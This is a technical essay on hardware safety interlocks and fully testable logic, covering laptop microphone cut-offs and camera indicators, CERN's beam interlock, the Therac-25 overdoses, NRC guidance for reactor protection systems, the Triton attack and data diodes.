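The main input is the position of the lid, which malware cannot change. One or more sensors detect it, for example by measuring a magnetic field or the angle of the hinge, and send a signal directly to a small logic circuit that nobody can reprogram. The signal may flicker when the lid is almost shut, so the circuit can wait for a steady signal, use different thresholds for closing and opening, or delay the cut-off by up to half a second. Each of these methods requires a little memory.

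The logic then disables either the wires that carry sound data to the main chip or an input that the microphone needs to work, such as its clock signal. Cutting the data wires is easier to defend because it works whatever the microphone does, while cutting an input is safe only if the microphone cannot work without it. The iSight's standby signal was also an input that was supposed to stop the sensor, but the sensor could keep running despite it.

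Apple had to protect the lid sensor too. Some of these sensors need calibration, and if software could change the calibration, the sensor might report an open lid at every angle. The factory therefore locks the sensitive values permanently, which makes repairs harder. Hackaday (2023) reported that independent repairers who replaced a MacBook's lid sensor had to transfer the chip holding the calibration data from the old part, until someone began selling a €169 tool that could calibrate a new one. For a current model, Apple's *MacBook Air (13-inch, M5) Lid Angle Sensor* recommends running Repair Assistant software after a replacement. The lock is meant to stop software from changing the calibration, not to stop an attacker who can open the laptop and change its parts.

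Apple says the disconnect on most of these laptops works in "hardware alone", so even software with full control of macOS, or the firmware on the T2 chip, should not be able to turn the microphone on. Apple's original document of October 2018, quoted by CyberScoop, applied the phrase to all laptops with the T2 chip. By April 2020 Apple had narrowed the claim, and the wording that Gruber (2020) reproduced included 15-inch MacBook Pros only from 2019 onwards, which left out the 2018 model.

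An owner of that model could hardly have discovered the difference, because a recording goes silent when the lid is closed whether a circuit or firmware cuts the sound. Apple has published a circuit diagram, which gives researchers something definite to check, but most users have to trust the company.

Apple says the camera has no such cut-off because the closed lid completely blocks its view. Sound passes through the lid, so the microphone needs a circuit to disconnect it. One of Schneier's readers argued that the gap at the edge of a closed lid might still let in enough light for a crude image. Another argued that the real danger is an open laptop, and that Apple could have fitted a switch for that case. The microphone cut-off doesn't help when the laptop is open either, and laptops rarely have a separate light for the microphone.

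### Indicators drawn on the screen

Phones and some newer computers have no separate camera light. iPhones and the MacBook Neo show a green dot on the display, while recent MacBook Airs and MacBook Pros have a dedicated light next to the camera, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera* (2026).

iOS 14 added a green dot to iPhones to show when the camera is in use, and an orange one for the microphone. The system sends a message to SpringBoard, the program that runs the home screen, which then updates the status bar. Ordinary apps can't interfere with this, but the dots depend on a message between two pieces of software. Smalley, in *Research*, reported in February 2026 that the security company Jamf had found spyware called Predator suppressing both dots by intercepting that message at a single point, while the phone otherwise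 worked normally. AppleInsider stresses that the attacker must already have deeply compromised the phone, which is when an independent indicator would be useful.

Apple has since moved the software that draws the dot out of the main operating system. According to iMore's *This secret M4 iPad security feature keeps your camera and microphone more*, the M4 iPad Pro was the first device with what Apple calls the Secure Indicator Light. The software runs in an "exclave", a small operating system isolated from the main one, and the two can communicate only through a narrow interface. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* claims that on the MacBook Neo, even malware with full control of macOS should be unable to use the camera without the dot appearing.

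That note is two sentences long and does not explain the mechanism. *Modern iOS Security Features* (2025) examined Apple's code and found that the component controlling the indicator also appears to start and stop the sensors. Its account of how the request to show the dot reaches the display is speculative. If the finding about the sensors is right, the new design avoids the iSight's flaw because the component that shows the dot does not rely on the main operating system to report that the camera is on, though this monitor is still programmable.

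The developer Guilherme Rambo told Daring Fireball that the MacBook Neo's on-screen camera indicator was "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light" and had the advantage of covering the microphone too. The security expert Bruce Schneier also called it well designed. *The Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera Indicator* (2026) quotes Saagar Jha, who considers it a good choice where there is no wired light, but "substantially less secure than having one", since sophisticated attacks often gain control of more than the main operating system. Jha's ranking seems right for the camera, provided that the wired light is on whenever the sensor has power, but the microphone usually has no wired light to compare with the on-screen indicator.

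Another weakness of an on-screen indicator is that it shares the display with everything else. One of Schneier's readers noted that a full-screen program could surround the green dot with more green. The user may then miss the warning even if the circuit or software behind it is isolated and works perfectly.

A separate light has a version of this problem when others need protection from the person operating the camera. Meta's smart glasses have a light to warn bystanders, and the wearer may want to hide it. In July 2026, *Meta will disable the camera on AI smart glasses if you tamper* (Sarwar, 2026) reported an update that disables the camera if the wearer covers the light or tampers with it. The following month, *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (Schenck, 2026) reported that the glasses had checked the light only when a recording started, so they missed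 anything that happened to it afterwards. Meta began rolling out a fix.

Another of Schneier's readers prefers the sliding shutter on a Lenovo laptop, which blocks the camera mechanically and takes no input that software could falsify. It works only if the user remembers to close it, and it doesn't stop the microphone from recording. Apple doesn't fit a shutter, and warns that closing a MacBook with an added camera cover thicker than 0.1 millimetres may damage the display.

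## Hardware interlocks on particle accelerators: the Large Hadron Collider and the Therac-25

The interlock on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the physics laboratory CERN collides protons, combines about 230 inputs, whereas a laptop's microphone cut-off has one main input. Two beams circulate in opposite directions, and at full design energy each stores 362 megajoules, enough to heat and melt about 500 kilograms of copper, according to Kwiatkowski and Todd's *Dependable Design Flow for Protection Systems Using Programmable Logic Devices*. *A Beam Interlock System for CERN High Energy Accelerators* (Todd, 2006) reports estimates that losing 0.005% of such a beam into the machine would damage it. Only the beam dump, a purpose-built graphite block, can absorb a whole beam undamaged.

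CERN's Beam Interlock System determines whether a beam may keep circulating. Equipment around the ring, such as vacuum gauges, magnet power supplies and detectors of stray particles, sends it signals called permits, which mean "ready for beam". The system combines the permits with a logical AND, so if a single one disappears, the beam goes into the dump.

Todd compared three technologies for enforcing it. Microprocessors were fast but needed software, and a British study had found that up to 10% of the modules in highly safety-critical programs deviated from the specification. Programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run factory machinery, also execute programs. Todd ranked their special safety versions as the safest of the three technologies, but they take milliseconds to react. The beam completes a turn in about 90 microseconds, and CERN wanted a dump request to reach the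 beam dump from anywhere on the ring within about 100 microseconds. Todd therefore chose simple programmable logic, which ranked slightly lower for safety but was fast enough. CERN uses programmable logic controllers to protect its magnets' power circuits. For some critical magnets, where a millisecond is too long, it adds a CPLD in parallel.

### From a magnet fault to the dump

If the current in an important magnet starts to drift, a dedicated monitor can detect the drift within about 60 microseconds and withdraw its permit. The monitor sends the permit as duplicate signals, A and B, to an interface box in the same rack. The box passes both along a cable of up to 1.2 kilometres to the nearest controller, which accepts up to 14 permits. One CPLD in the controller ANDs the A signals together and another ANDs the B signals. The controller changes its output about 20 microseconds after it detects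 the lost permit, according to Puccio, Castañeda Serra and colleagues in *The CERN Beam Interlock System*.

Optical fibres carry the result to the dump. A generator sends a signal of about 10 megahertz around the ring through every controller, and each controller passes it on only while its own AND outputs 1. When a controller blocks the signal, a detector at the dump counts too few pulses. It counts for 5 microseconds and allows two errors, because otherwise noise on the fibres could trigger the dump of a healthy beam.

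Each beam has one loop running clockwise and another running anticlockwise, so the interruption reaches the dump by the shorter route, which is never more than half the ring. Light in a glass fibre covers half the ring in about 70 microseconds. The dump then waits up to one turn for a 3-microsecond gap in the beam, switches on the magnets that steer the beam out, and empties the ring during the next turn.

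Once a controller on the ring withdraws its permission, the permission stays withdrawn until someone rearms the controller. Otherwise, a loose connection that made contact again could restore permission before anyone investigated.

### Making faults look like a missing permit

The fibre carries an oscillating light. A steady light would have been simpler, but a component stuck at "on" could produce the same signal, while a broken component is very unlikely to oscillate at the right frequency. Todd found an exception in the controllers for the lines that carry beams between accelerators. These controllers do not hold a stop, so if the incoming signal stuck at 1 while the controller's own permission flickered rapidly, the flicker would appear on the fibre and might pass for a valid signal. Todd proposed a small memory circuit that changes its output only when the incoming signal changes, though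 it made the pulse timing less regular.

The electrical connections follow the same principle. A broken cable reads as a missing permit. On the CPLD, the pins beside each permit input carry the supply voltage, so a stray piece of metal bridging two pins also reads as a missing permit. One such short occurred on a controller's data bus during early operation.

CERN also put the decision and the monitoring on separate chips. The two CPLDs decide whether to permit beam, while an FPGA on the same board records each change to the nearest microsecond and helps with tests. Engineers can update the FPGA over the network, but not the CPLDs. The separation is incomplete because the FPGA also passes on a software permit, which the CPLDs treat as a fifteenth input. During early operation on the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), the smaller accelerator that feeds the LHC, this permit caused several hours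 of downtime. It could stop the beam needlessly but could not override a missing hardware permit.

Different engineers wrote the VHDL for the two CPLDs from the same specification. If a mistake in the A circuit's code causes it to miss a lost permit, the B circuit can still trigger the dump. An error in the specification could affect both circuits.

### Masking half the inputs

When operators set up the collider, they need to run weak beams before all the equipment is ready. They can therefore mask seven of a controller's 14 inputs, meaning that the circuit ignores a missing permit, but only while a "safe beam" flag shows that the beam is too weak to cause damage. For each of these seven inputs, the rule is:

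- Accept = Permit OR (Mask AND Safe beam)

Permits from the other seven are always required. If the beam becomes dangerous, the flag turns off and every mask immediately stops working, whatever the operators have selected.

With 14 permits and no masks, the AND has 2^14, or 16,384, input combinations, and only one of them allows beam. Adding seven mask bits and the flag raises the total to 2^22, or 4,194,304. When the flag is off, all 14 permits must be present and the masks have no effect, so 128 combinations allow beam. When the flag is on, the seven unmaskable permits must be present, and each maskable input is acceptable in three of its four combinations of permit and mask. That gives 3^7, or 2,187, more combinations, for a total of 2,315. A tester could try all four million combinations in under 90 seconds, even at one every 20 microseconds.

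This count covers only the core rule. The real CPLD has about 60 critical signals, most of them inputs, and trying every combination would take years at a billion tests a second. It also has memory, in the form of a six-bit counter on each input that filters out interruptions shorter than 1.6 microseconds so that electrical noise doesn't trigger a beam dump. The inputs stay separate until the AND that joins all 14, so an engineer can still check one input's circuit thoroughly and then check the AND.

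The counters introduce a danger that a plain AND gate would not. Every new interruption restarts the count, so a permit that flickers fast enough can look steady indefinitely. A stopped clock is also dangerous, because the CPLD then keeps acting on the last inputs it stored. In both cases, Todd relies on the monitoring FPGA to detect the problem and on software to alert the operators, although the design otherwise keeps the FPGA and software out of the safety decision.

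### Verifying the safe-beam flag

If the flag wrongly marked the beam as safe, operators could mask half the interlock's inputs while the beam was strong enough to damage the machine. The Safe Machine Parameters system, which produces the flag, is therefore part of the interlock's trusted computing base. A broken wire makes the flag read "dangerous", but a circuit that miscalculates the flag could still make it read "safe".

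Kwiatkowski and Todd describe how CERN tried to prevent this, using a similar flag for the SPS as their example. They split the calculation into small blocks. One block receives two readings of the beam's intensity and selects a valid one, or substitutes a fail-safe value if neither is valid. Another compares the result with a limit. They specified the function in predicate logic, an unambiguous formal notation. They note that it also allows mathematical checks that the specification is complete and consistent.

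Each block had to be small enough for engineers to simulate completely. For example, a block that compares a 16-bit reading with a fixed limit has 65,536 possible inputs. Engineers then joined the blocks, simulated the combined design and tested the actual chip with equipment that could add noise to its inputs. The paper contains no proof that the finished circuit matches the formal specification, and it calls the approach a work in progress.

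Simulation of the larger parts was not exhaustive. In *Dependable Design Using Programmable Logic Devices*, Castañeda Serra, Kwiatkowski and Todd report tests of a redesigned receiver for the system. Engineers had moved its non-critical functions to a second FPGA, which reduced the critical chip's use of memory blocks from 21% to zero. The tests exercised 92.9% of the statements in the hardware description and 85.6% of the conditions that control its branches, up from 91.9% and 81.7%. Even tests that exercise every statement can leave some inputs untried. For example, a test of the speed limiter with the missing wire could exercise every statement without trying a setting above 127.

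### Predicted failures and the operating record

Before the LHC started, Todd estimated how often the interlock would fail by listing its components, the ways each could break and the consequences. Puccio and colleagues give the results:

| Failure | Predicted rate per hour | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dump | 3.3 × 10^-9 | One in 35,000 years of continuous operation |
| False dump | 9.1 × 10^-4 | Between three and four in a year of 4,000 operating hours |

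The requirement was fewer than 10^-7 missed dumps per hour, and the predicted rate was 30 times lower. False dumps are far more common by design. Doubling the signal paths makes a missed dump much less likely, because both paths must fail, but it also adds parts that can stop the beam by mistake. CERN duplicated the power supplies to recover some of the lost availability. The equipment itself was cheap, but a false dump can end a ten-hour run early. A crate that holds two controllers cost almost 10,000 Swiss francs, compared with 2.9 billion for the collider's materials.

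Todd warned that such figures are statistical predictions and cannot show that the system *will* meet its requirements. They also assume a full test before every run, and they count only component failures, not errors in the VHDL code.

By 2010, according to Puccio and colleagues, the interlock had served the SPS since 2006 with 99.996% availability and one stop, caused by a failed controller module. On the LHC, which had restarted in November 2009, it had handled about 1,000 emergency dumps, and only a few redundant power supplies had failed. *The Consolidation of the CERN Beam Interlock System* (Johnson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reported that the interlock had never had a blind failure in operation, meaning a failure to notice a missing permit. *Testing Aspects of the CERN Beam Interlock System Prior to Installation* (Colinet, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) described "15 years of flawless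 operation", which slightly overstates the record, given the stop on the SPS.

This record is strong evidence that the design has no common, dangerous mistake, but it can't confirm the predicted rate. Fifteen years at 4,000 hours a year would be 60,000 hours. Running that long without a missed dump shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 20,000 hours, and the predicted rate is about 15,000 times lower than that limit.

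### A larger replacement

Many of the interlock's parts are now obsolete, and CERN is replacing it as part of an upgrade that will make the LHC produce far more collisions. CERN planned to install the new interlock during a long shutdown starting in July 2026. It expects the upgraded collider to start operating in 2030 (CERN, *HiLumi LHC*, 2026).

Each new controller accepts 20 permits, which raises the number of input combinations for the AND to 2^20, or about a million, before any masks. *Design Considerations for CERN's Second-Generation Beam Interlock System*, by Romera, Bolton and colleagues, explains that the A and B circuits now sit on separate boards so that damage to one is less likely to disable both. The paper sets targets of less than one false dump a year and less than one blind failure in 1,000 years.

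The new system also distinguishes a dump request from a broken fibre. In the old system, the two look the same at the dump because the signal disappears in both cases, which is safe but makes faults harder to diagnose. When a new controller loses a permit, it replaces the "true" frequency with a much lower "false" one, of roughly 0.9 megahertz, so no signal at all means that something has broken.

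The hardware and code around the simple rule have grown. Colinet and colleagues count more than 3,000 circuit boards, including spares, for all of CERN's accelerators, and over 120,000 lines of firmware and supporting scripts. The "firmware" includes the hardware descriptions for the one to three FPGAs on each board, so much of it describes circuits, though people still have to write it correctly. Johnson and colleagues report that the boards for paths A and B can also load their different designs from one shared configuration file. This makes it harder to install the wrong version by hand, but an error in preparing the file could now affect both paths.

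CERN's main answer is more testing. Computers check and simulate the firmware every night, and a test rig runs complete scenarios on real boards for 108 hours a week. These tests have found rare faults that engineers would probably have missed otherwise. Analysis on paper has also found weak points. CERN's *CIBDS FMECA* (2024) examined a board that sends a backup request to the beam dump. It traced all the board's predicted blind failures, 15.5 per billion hours, to one way an oscillator can fail.

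The old interlock's record does not transfer to its replacement. In *Balancing Stability and Ambition*, Felsberger, Asko and colleagues (2026) studied what had stopped the LHC since 2022. They found that most of the lost time came from long faults with hidden causes, often introduced by recent upgrades, and saw little sign that the accelerator as a whole was wearing out. Their findings cover all the collider's equipment and do not single out the interlock.

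### The Therac-25

The LHC's interlock protects equipment, but the Therac-25, a smaller accelerator that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built to treat cancer, aimed its beam at people. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, several of them fatal.

The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam roughly 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment at a metal target, and a filter evened out the result. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The great danger was the strong beam with no target and filter in its way, and the rule against it is simple enough for a gate:

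- Strong beam permitted = Target and filter in place

The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep the beam safe. It also had a computer, but its basic design had worked without one. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software, some of which it reused from its earlier machines.

At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. When this happened, the software set the turntable for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. The same thing happened to another patient three weeks later, and both patients died. The screen had shown only "Malfunction 54", which did not indicate an overdose.

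A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added 1 to a one-byte variable and checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. A byte returns to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. A badly designed circuit could have the same flaw, as the message counter that wraps round to zero did. But a separate interlock that sensed the turntable directly would have blocked the beam whatever the variable's value.

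The Therac-20 is close to a test of that claim. After the Texas accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, investigated why his centre's Therac-20 kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers when new students used it. The students typed in unusual sequences, which triggered a software error like the one in Texas. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because its protective circuits kept the beam off.

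The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Still, the Therac-20's hardware stopped a closely related fault before it could hurt anyone. A drawback of good interlocks is that they can hide faults in the software behind them. The Therac-20's clean record made its software look safer than it was, and AECL then built the Therac-25 without some of the hardware that had produced that record.

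AECL had also calculated failure rates. Its 1983 safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^-11, but left out errors in the program. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL suspected the switches that sensed the turntable's position. It modified the system and claimed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude, but the overdoses continued. CERN's prediction also leaves out design errors, but CERN had a much smaller circuit to check, and two engineers designed it separately.

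AECL's eventual repairs included software corrections and a hardware circuit, independent of the computer, that could shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner warn against treating individual bug fixes as the solution, because AECL had repeatedly fixed one suspected cause and declared the machine safe. They also fault AECL for responding slowly to reports from hospitals and for poor software engineering, problems that an interlock would not have corrected.

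## Reactor and plant safety systems: logic simple enough to test completely

AECL left programming errors out of its calculation that the Therac-25's computer would almost never select the wrong energy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead expects designers of digital safety systems for reactors to assume that the logic contains an undiscovered error unless they can give good grounds for ruling one out. One ground it accepts is logic so simple that engineers have tested everything it can do.

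A reactor protection system measures quantities such as coolant pressure, coolant temperature and the rate of fission, and compares each with a limit called a setpoint. If a reading crosses its setpoint, the system trips the reactor. In a pressurised-water reactor, breakers open and cut the current to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core, so the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. A loss of power also makes the rods fall, so the design is fail-safe. Related circuits start the emergency cooling.

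Many plants have four channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, and trip the reactor when at least two channels vote to. Of the 16 combinations of four votes, 11 cause a trip. The reactor can still trip if one channel is dead, and one false alarm isn't enough to trip it.

This protection depends on the channels failing separately. If each channel independently fails to respond in one emergency out of a thousand, the system misses a trip only when at least three fail together, which happens in about four emergencies in a billion. But if all four channels contain the same logic, a design flaw that appears in one emergency out of 100,000 disables them all at once, and the system misses about 2,500 times as many trips.

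Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to look for such failures in early 1969, before digital protection systems existed. Digital systems create new ways for them to occur, because redundant channels often contain identical logic and may share networks or power supplies. A design flaw can also start safety equipment when it isn't needed. According to the NRC, an emergency cooling system that starts only partly, while the display shows success, may take operators longer to sort out than one that never starts.

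The NRC doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of common-cause failures in digital systems. When the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked to use best estimates, NRC staff replied in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that there was too little experience to support any. Reviewers may still accept a cautious value below 100% if the applicant can justify it.

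### The NRC's criteria for complete testing

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (Revision 9, 2024) tells the agency's reviewers how to judge a designer's defences against common-cause failure. It is guidance, not law, so an applicant may propose another method but must explain why it is acceptable. For the most important systems, such as the one that trips the reactor, the applicant must do a detailed assessment.

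The applicant can remove a possible failure from further consideration through diversity, testing or another technically sound technique. The applicant can instead provide separate protection against the failure, or show that the plant could tolerate it or that it adds little risk. Different parts of one system may use different methods.

For testing to be enough on its own, all these conditions must hold:

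- The tests cover every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of inputs. Unused inputs are exempt if the system can force them into a defined safe state.
- For analogue inputs, the tests cover every combination over the entire operating range, including defined conditions above and below it.
- The tests cover every logic path that the system can execute, each of its modes of operation and every transition between modes.
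- Testers check every output in every case against test cases that they established beforehand.
- The system they test accurately represents the one that the plant will install.
- The results take account of possible false activations.

*Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Thomas and Scarola, 2018) reproduces a shorter definition from an earlier version. It required a system to be simple enough for engineers to test every combination of inputs and every sequence of device states, and to verify all outputs in every case. The NRC called this "100% tested".

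The ninth revision dates from May 2024. A year later, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to completely revise its regulations and guidance, with final versions due by November 2026. An applicant would therefore need to confirm that these criteria still apply.

A two-out-of-four voter has only 16 input combinations, but the tester also has to try them in sequence to show that the voter has no memory. If a designer writing in a hardware description language forgets to specify the output for one combination, the design tool may add a storage bit that holds the previous output. The circuit's answer for that combination is then right or wrong depending on the input that came before. Testing all 256 ordered pairs of input combinations would expose the mistake.

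When a circuit is designed to have memory, the number of possible input sequences has no limit. The one-bit door lock can receive more than a million different sequences of just ten inputs. Eight tests cover sequences of every length, but only if the tester can set the stored bit to either value and knows that the lock has no other memory. If the NRC's criterion is taken literally, no finite set of tests could satisfy it for a device with memory. An applicant would have to argue from the design that a finite set of tests represents all the others, so the case would rest on analysis as well as testing.

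### Why a circuit is still "software"

The NRC treats an FPGA's logic as software even if the FPGA runs no program. Its definition of "software" includes firmware and "logic developed from software-based development systems", with hardware description languages as the example. Thomas, of Idaho National Laboratory (INL), and Scarola, a consultant, explain that FPGAs and CPLDs deserve the same concern as ordinary software because the same kind of development process can introduce defects into them.

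The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the guidance to cover only software failures. NRC staff declined in *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19*, because hardware can also contain undiscovered design defects. The NRC's *Developing a Technical Basis for Embedded Digital Devices and Emerging Technologies* warns that replacement parts may contain undeclared digital devices. A plant may therefore not know that it has a digital device to assess.

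Macadam's case for circuits was about attackers, while the NRC's guidance on common-cause failure is about mistakes. Both concerns apply to the speed limiter with the missing wire. No attacker could reprogram it, but four identical copies would all pass the same forbidden settings. Complete testing would find that mistake, but not whether someone could later alter the circuit. The NRC handles cybersecurity mostly through separate rules.

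### Objections to the criteria

In 2020, Scarola's firm, Nuclear Automation Engineering, commented on a draft of the eighth revision. It pointed out that an analogue input has infinitely many values and can rise or fall from each of them in infinitely many ways. The firm argued that a finite number of tests might support a qualitative judgement about less important systems, but not the deterministic assessment required for the most important ones.

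In a digital device, a converter turns the analogue voltage into a number, which makes the logic after it easier to test. A 12-bit converter produces only 4,096 values, so an engineer can easily test a comparison with one fixed setpoint. But a calculation that combines four such readings has 2^48 possible inputs, and testing them at a million a second would take about nine years. The converter would still need separate checks because its input is analogue. In its published replies to comments on the eighth revision, the NRC does not discuss analogue inputs, and the ninth revision still requires testing every combination over the entire range.

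The firm also objected to the draft's references to defects introduced during fabrication. It argued that if testing had to rule those out, engineers would have to test every manufactured component exhaustively, even simple ones. The staff added the word "design" to "latent defect", but in reply to a different comment. The current criteria call for tests on a system that accurately represents the installed one, which seems to allow engineers to test one representative unit. Quality control then has to ensure that the other units match it.

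The most serious objection may be the amount of testing required. Thomas and Scarola report that at least one project considered complete testing and found it impractical because of the number of input combinations and state sequences. They thought the method had never proved practical even for a small digital device. Designers still have a strong incentive to make it work, because the alternative is often to buy different equipment for different channels. A plant that uses the same pressure sensor everywhere needs fewer spare parts, procedures and training courses.

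Thomas and Scarola suggested reducing the number of tests by identifying combinations that put the device in the same state or can't affect its safety function. A later INL study applied "bounded exhaustive" testing, which covers every case within chosen limits, to a smart pressure transmitter, with promising results. Any such reduction depends on an argument that the omitted cases don't matter, and a mistake in that argument could leave a flaw undetected.

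In reply to Scarola, the staff agreed that diversity and testability were the only design attributes they had approved for ruling out a common-cause failure. They allowed for others, and the ninth revision now gives an example that the Nuclear Energy Institute requested, the watchdog timer. This is a separate counter that the main system must keep resetting. If the system freezes, the counter runs out and puts the equipment into its safe state. The watchdog must not depend on the main system's software. It can be a very small fixed-function monitor, but it detects only that the resets have stopped, so it misses a system that calculates the wrong answer and keeps resetting the counter.

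### A priority module and a protection platform

Complete testing is most plausible for a small part such as a priority module. A valve may receive commands from the protection system, a backup system and the ordinary plant controls, and the module decides which command it obeys. For a valve that must close in an emergency, a simplified rule would be:

- Open valve = Control open AND NOT Protection close AND NOT Backup close

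Only one of the eight input combinations opens the valve. The French company AREVA wrote a methodology for "100% Combinatorial Testing" of the priority module in the US version of its EPR reactor. Wells told the NRC in *AREVA NP Technical Report ANP-10310P* (2011) that the company had made the methodology part of the reactor's safety analysis. The NRC released a second revision in 2013 (NRC, *Submittal of ANP-10310P, Rev. 2*). AREVA suspended its application for the reactor in 2015, and no American plant used the design.

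A fully tested priority module can still enforce the wrong rule. The 2020 draft would have given the main protection system priority over its backup whenever the main system was available. Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that a main system with a hidden flaw would still appear available and could then block the backup. Under the rule above, either system can close the valve and neither can cancel the other's command. A module that followed the draft's rule could have passed every test, because testers compare outputs with the specification. The NRC puts errors in these higher-level requirements outside the scope of its guidance on common-cause failure and relies on a careful development process to catch them.

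NuScale, which designs small reactors, developed its Highly Integrated Protection System with Rock Creek Innovations. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* describes a platform built from FPGAs and discrete components that operates without software or microprocessors. Each safety module accepts up to four input units, which convert sensor signals into numbers. State machines in the FPGA process the numbers along three separate paths. Each path uses its own gates to perform the safety calculation and compare the result with a setpoint.

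If a gate in one path breaks, the other two paths can reveal the fault and keep the safety function working. The module also tests its converters continuously by inserting known voltages between the real readings. Both techniques could miss a design error, because all three paths perform the same calculation and could share the same mistake.

Paragon, which supplies the platform, says the basic defence against common-cause failure is diversity in its FPGA equipment, circuit designs and software tools. The platform uses two different FPGA technologies. The platform that the NRC approved in 2017 therefore relied on diversity, even though it had no software in the ordinary sense. The NRC describes the safety platform in NuScale's later standard design as FPGA-based too.

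The NRC's earlier guidance illustrated the benefit of diversity with four channels, two using one type of digital system and two using another. If a flaw disables both channels of one type, the other two can still supply the two votes needed for a trip. However, a random fault in either remaining channel would then prevent the trip.

Diversity must also extend beyond the chips. Under the NRC's criteria, each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts may not share power supplies, memory, communication links, or engineering and maintenance tools whose failure could defeat the function. An NRC reviewer would want the designer to justify a dependence like the shared configuration file in CERN's new interlock.

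The 2017 approval covered the platform's general design, but not the quality of the circuit boards or of the process that produced them. The NRC left full compliance to be judged in a review of each plant's complete system. A plant could build an unsafe system from approved modules, for example by choosing the wrong setpoints.

NuScale's designers limited who can change those setpoints, and when. Each module copies them from a memory chip into its logic when it starts, and does not read the chip again while in service. Before a maintenance workstation can alter the values, a technician has to turn a switch that takes the module out of service. The technician can then use a second switch to load the values. While the module is out of service, the voters receive either a forced "trip" or a bypass from that channel. With a forced trip, one more vote from the other three channels trips the reactor.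 With a bypass, two of those three must vote to trip.

The workstation runs ordinary software, so it remains a weak point. An attacker who controlled it could supply a false setpoint during maintenance, and the circuit would then compare every reading with that false value. But the attacker would have to wait for a technician to take each module out of service, and the technician could check the new values before putting the module back into service.

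### Triton

In 2017, attackers reached safety controllers with far weaker protection against such changes at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex range, did much the same job as a reactor protection system. They monitored the plant for dangerous conditions independently of its ordinary controls and shut down the process if necessary. But a Triconex controller is a programmable monitor. Its three processors run the same program and vote on the result, and engineers can load a new program over a network.

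The plant's safety depended on two assumptions, and both failed. Outsiders were not supposed to reach the workstation that programmed the controllers, but the attackers reached it through the plant's networks. Each controller was also supposed to accept new programs only when its key switch was in the "program" position, but the plant had left the keys in that position.

The attackers used malware, known as Triton, to put their own code on the controllers. In August 2017 some controllers detected mismatched code on their redundant processors, entered their fail-safe state and shut down the process. The security company FireEye, which investigated, reported in December that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. Investigators later linked a shutdown in June to the same intrusion. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced charges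 against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

The comparison between processors exposed the attack, but it could not be relied on to stop one. All three processors take their program from the same workstation, so an attacker who avoids mistakes can change all three in the same way, and their outputs will still match. Random faults are unlikely to affect three processors identically, but an intruder can cause such a common-cause failure on purpose.

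Leaving the key in the right position would have made the attack harder, but the key was not a complete defence. US government analysts found that once the malware was in a controller's memory, it could keep making changes even if someone turned the key back to "run". The controller's own software enforced the key's position, so software could also ignore it. The lock tab on an SD card has the same weakness. A switch that physically disconnected the program memory's write signal would not have depended on the controller's software.

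Schneider and FireEye recommended that plants keep the key in "run" except during planned changes and raise an alarm when it is not. They also recommended locking the controllers' cabinets, putting safety equipment on a separate network and keeping the programming workstation off every other network. Schneider recommended newer versions of the controller as well, because Triton had exploited a flaw in older firmware to gain greater privileges. Most of these measures restrict access to a monitor that remains programmable.

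FireEye also advised plants that need to send data out of the safety system to use a one-way gateway instead of an ordinary network connection. The NRC accepts one-way hardware for keeping intruders out of a reactor's safety systems. But it refused to tell the Nuclear Energy Institute that a one-way link from a safety system never needs further analysis, because shared information can cause failures. A gateway that only carries data out can't deliver a new program to the controllers, so engineers who need to reprogram them still have to connect a workstation on the protected side.

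## Hardware that checks data passing between networks

Armies and intelligence agencies have long used one-way gateways like the one FireEye recommended, because they keep secret and ordinary information on separate networks but still have to move some data between them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, lists examples of these transfers, including fixed-format messages between government and military systems, business files entering an isolated system, and bulk data flowing from a sensitive network into a classified one.

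When two such networks are connected, data entering the more sensitive one may carry malware, and data leaving it may carry secrets. The sender may be hostile, or may be an honest person whose computer an attacker controls. The equipment that manages these transfers is called a cross-domain system. It often includes a guard, which Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues define in *vCDS* as a trusted application that analyses a communication's content and determines whether the security policy allows it. Such a guard is a program, so like the malware scanner ClamAV, it is vulnerable to a hostile sender who chooses its input.

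### Data diodes

The simplest cross-domain hardware is the data diode, which physically lets data pass in only one direction and doesn't inspect content. A common design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so no software there can send anything back. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) make the same argument in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* about satellite and television receivers that contain no transmitter. They consider the lack of a transmitter stronger protection than a network setting that forbids replies, because equipment that has a transmitter can send data if the setting changes.

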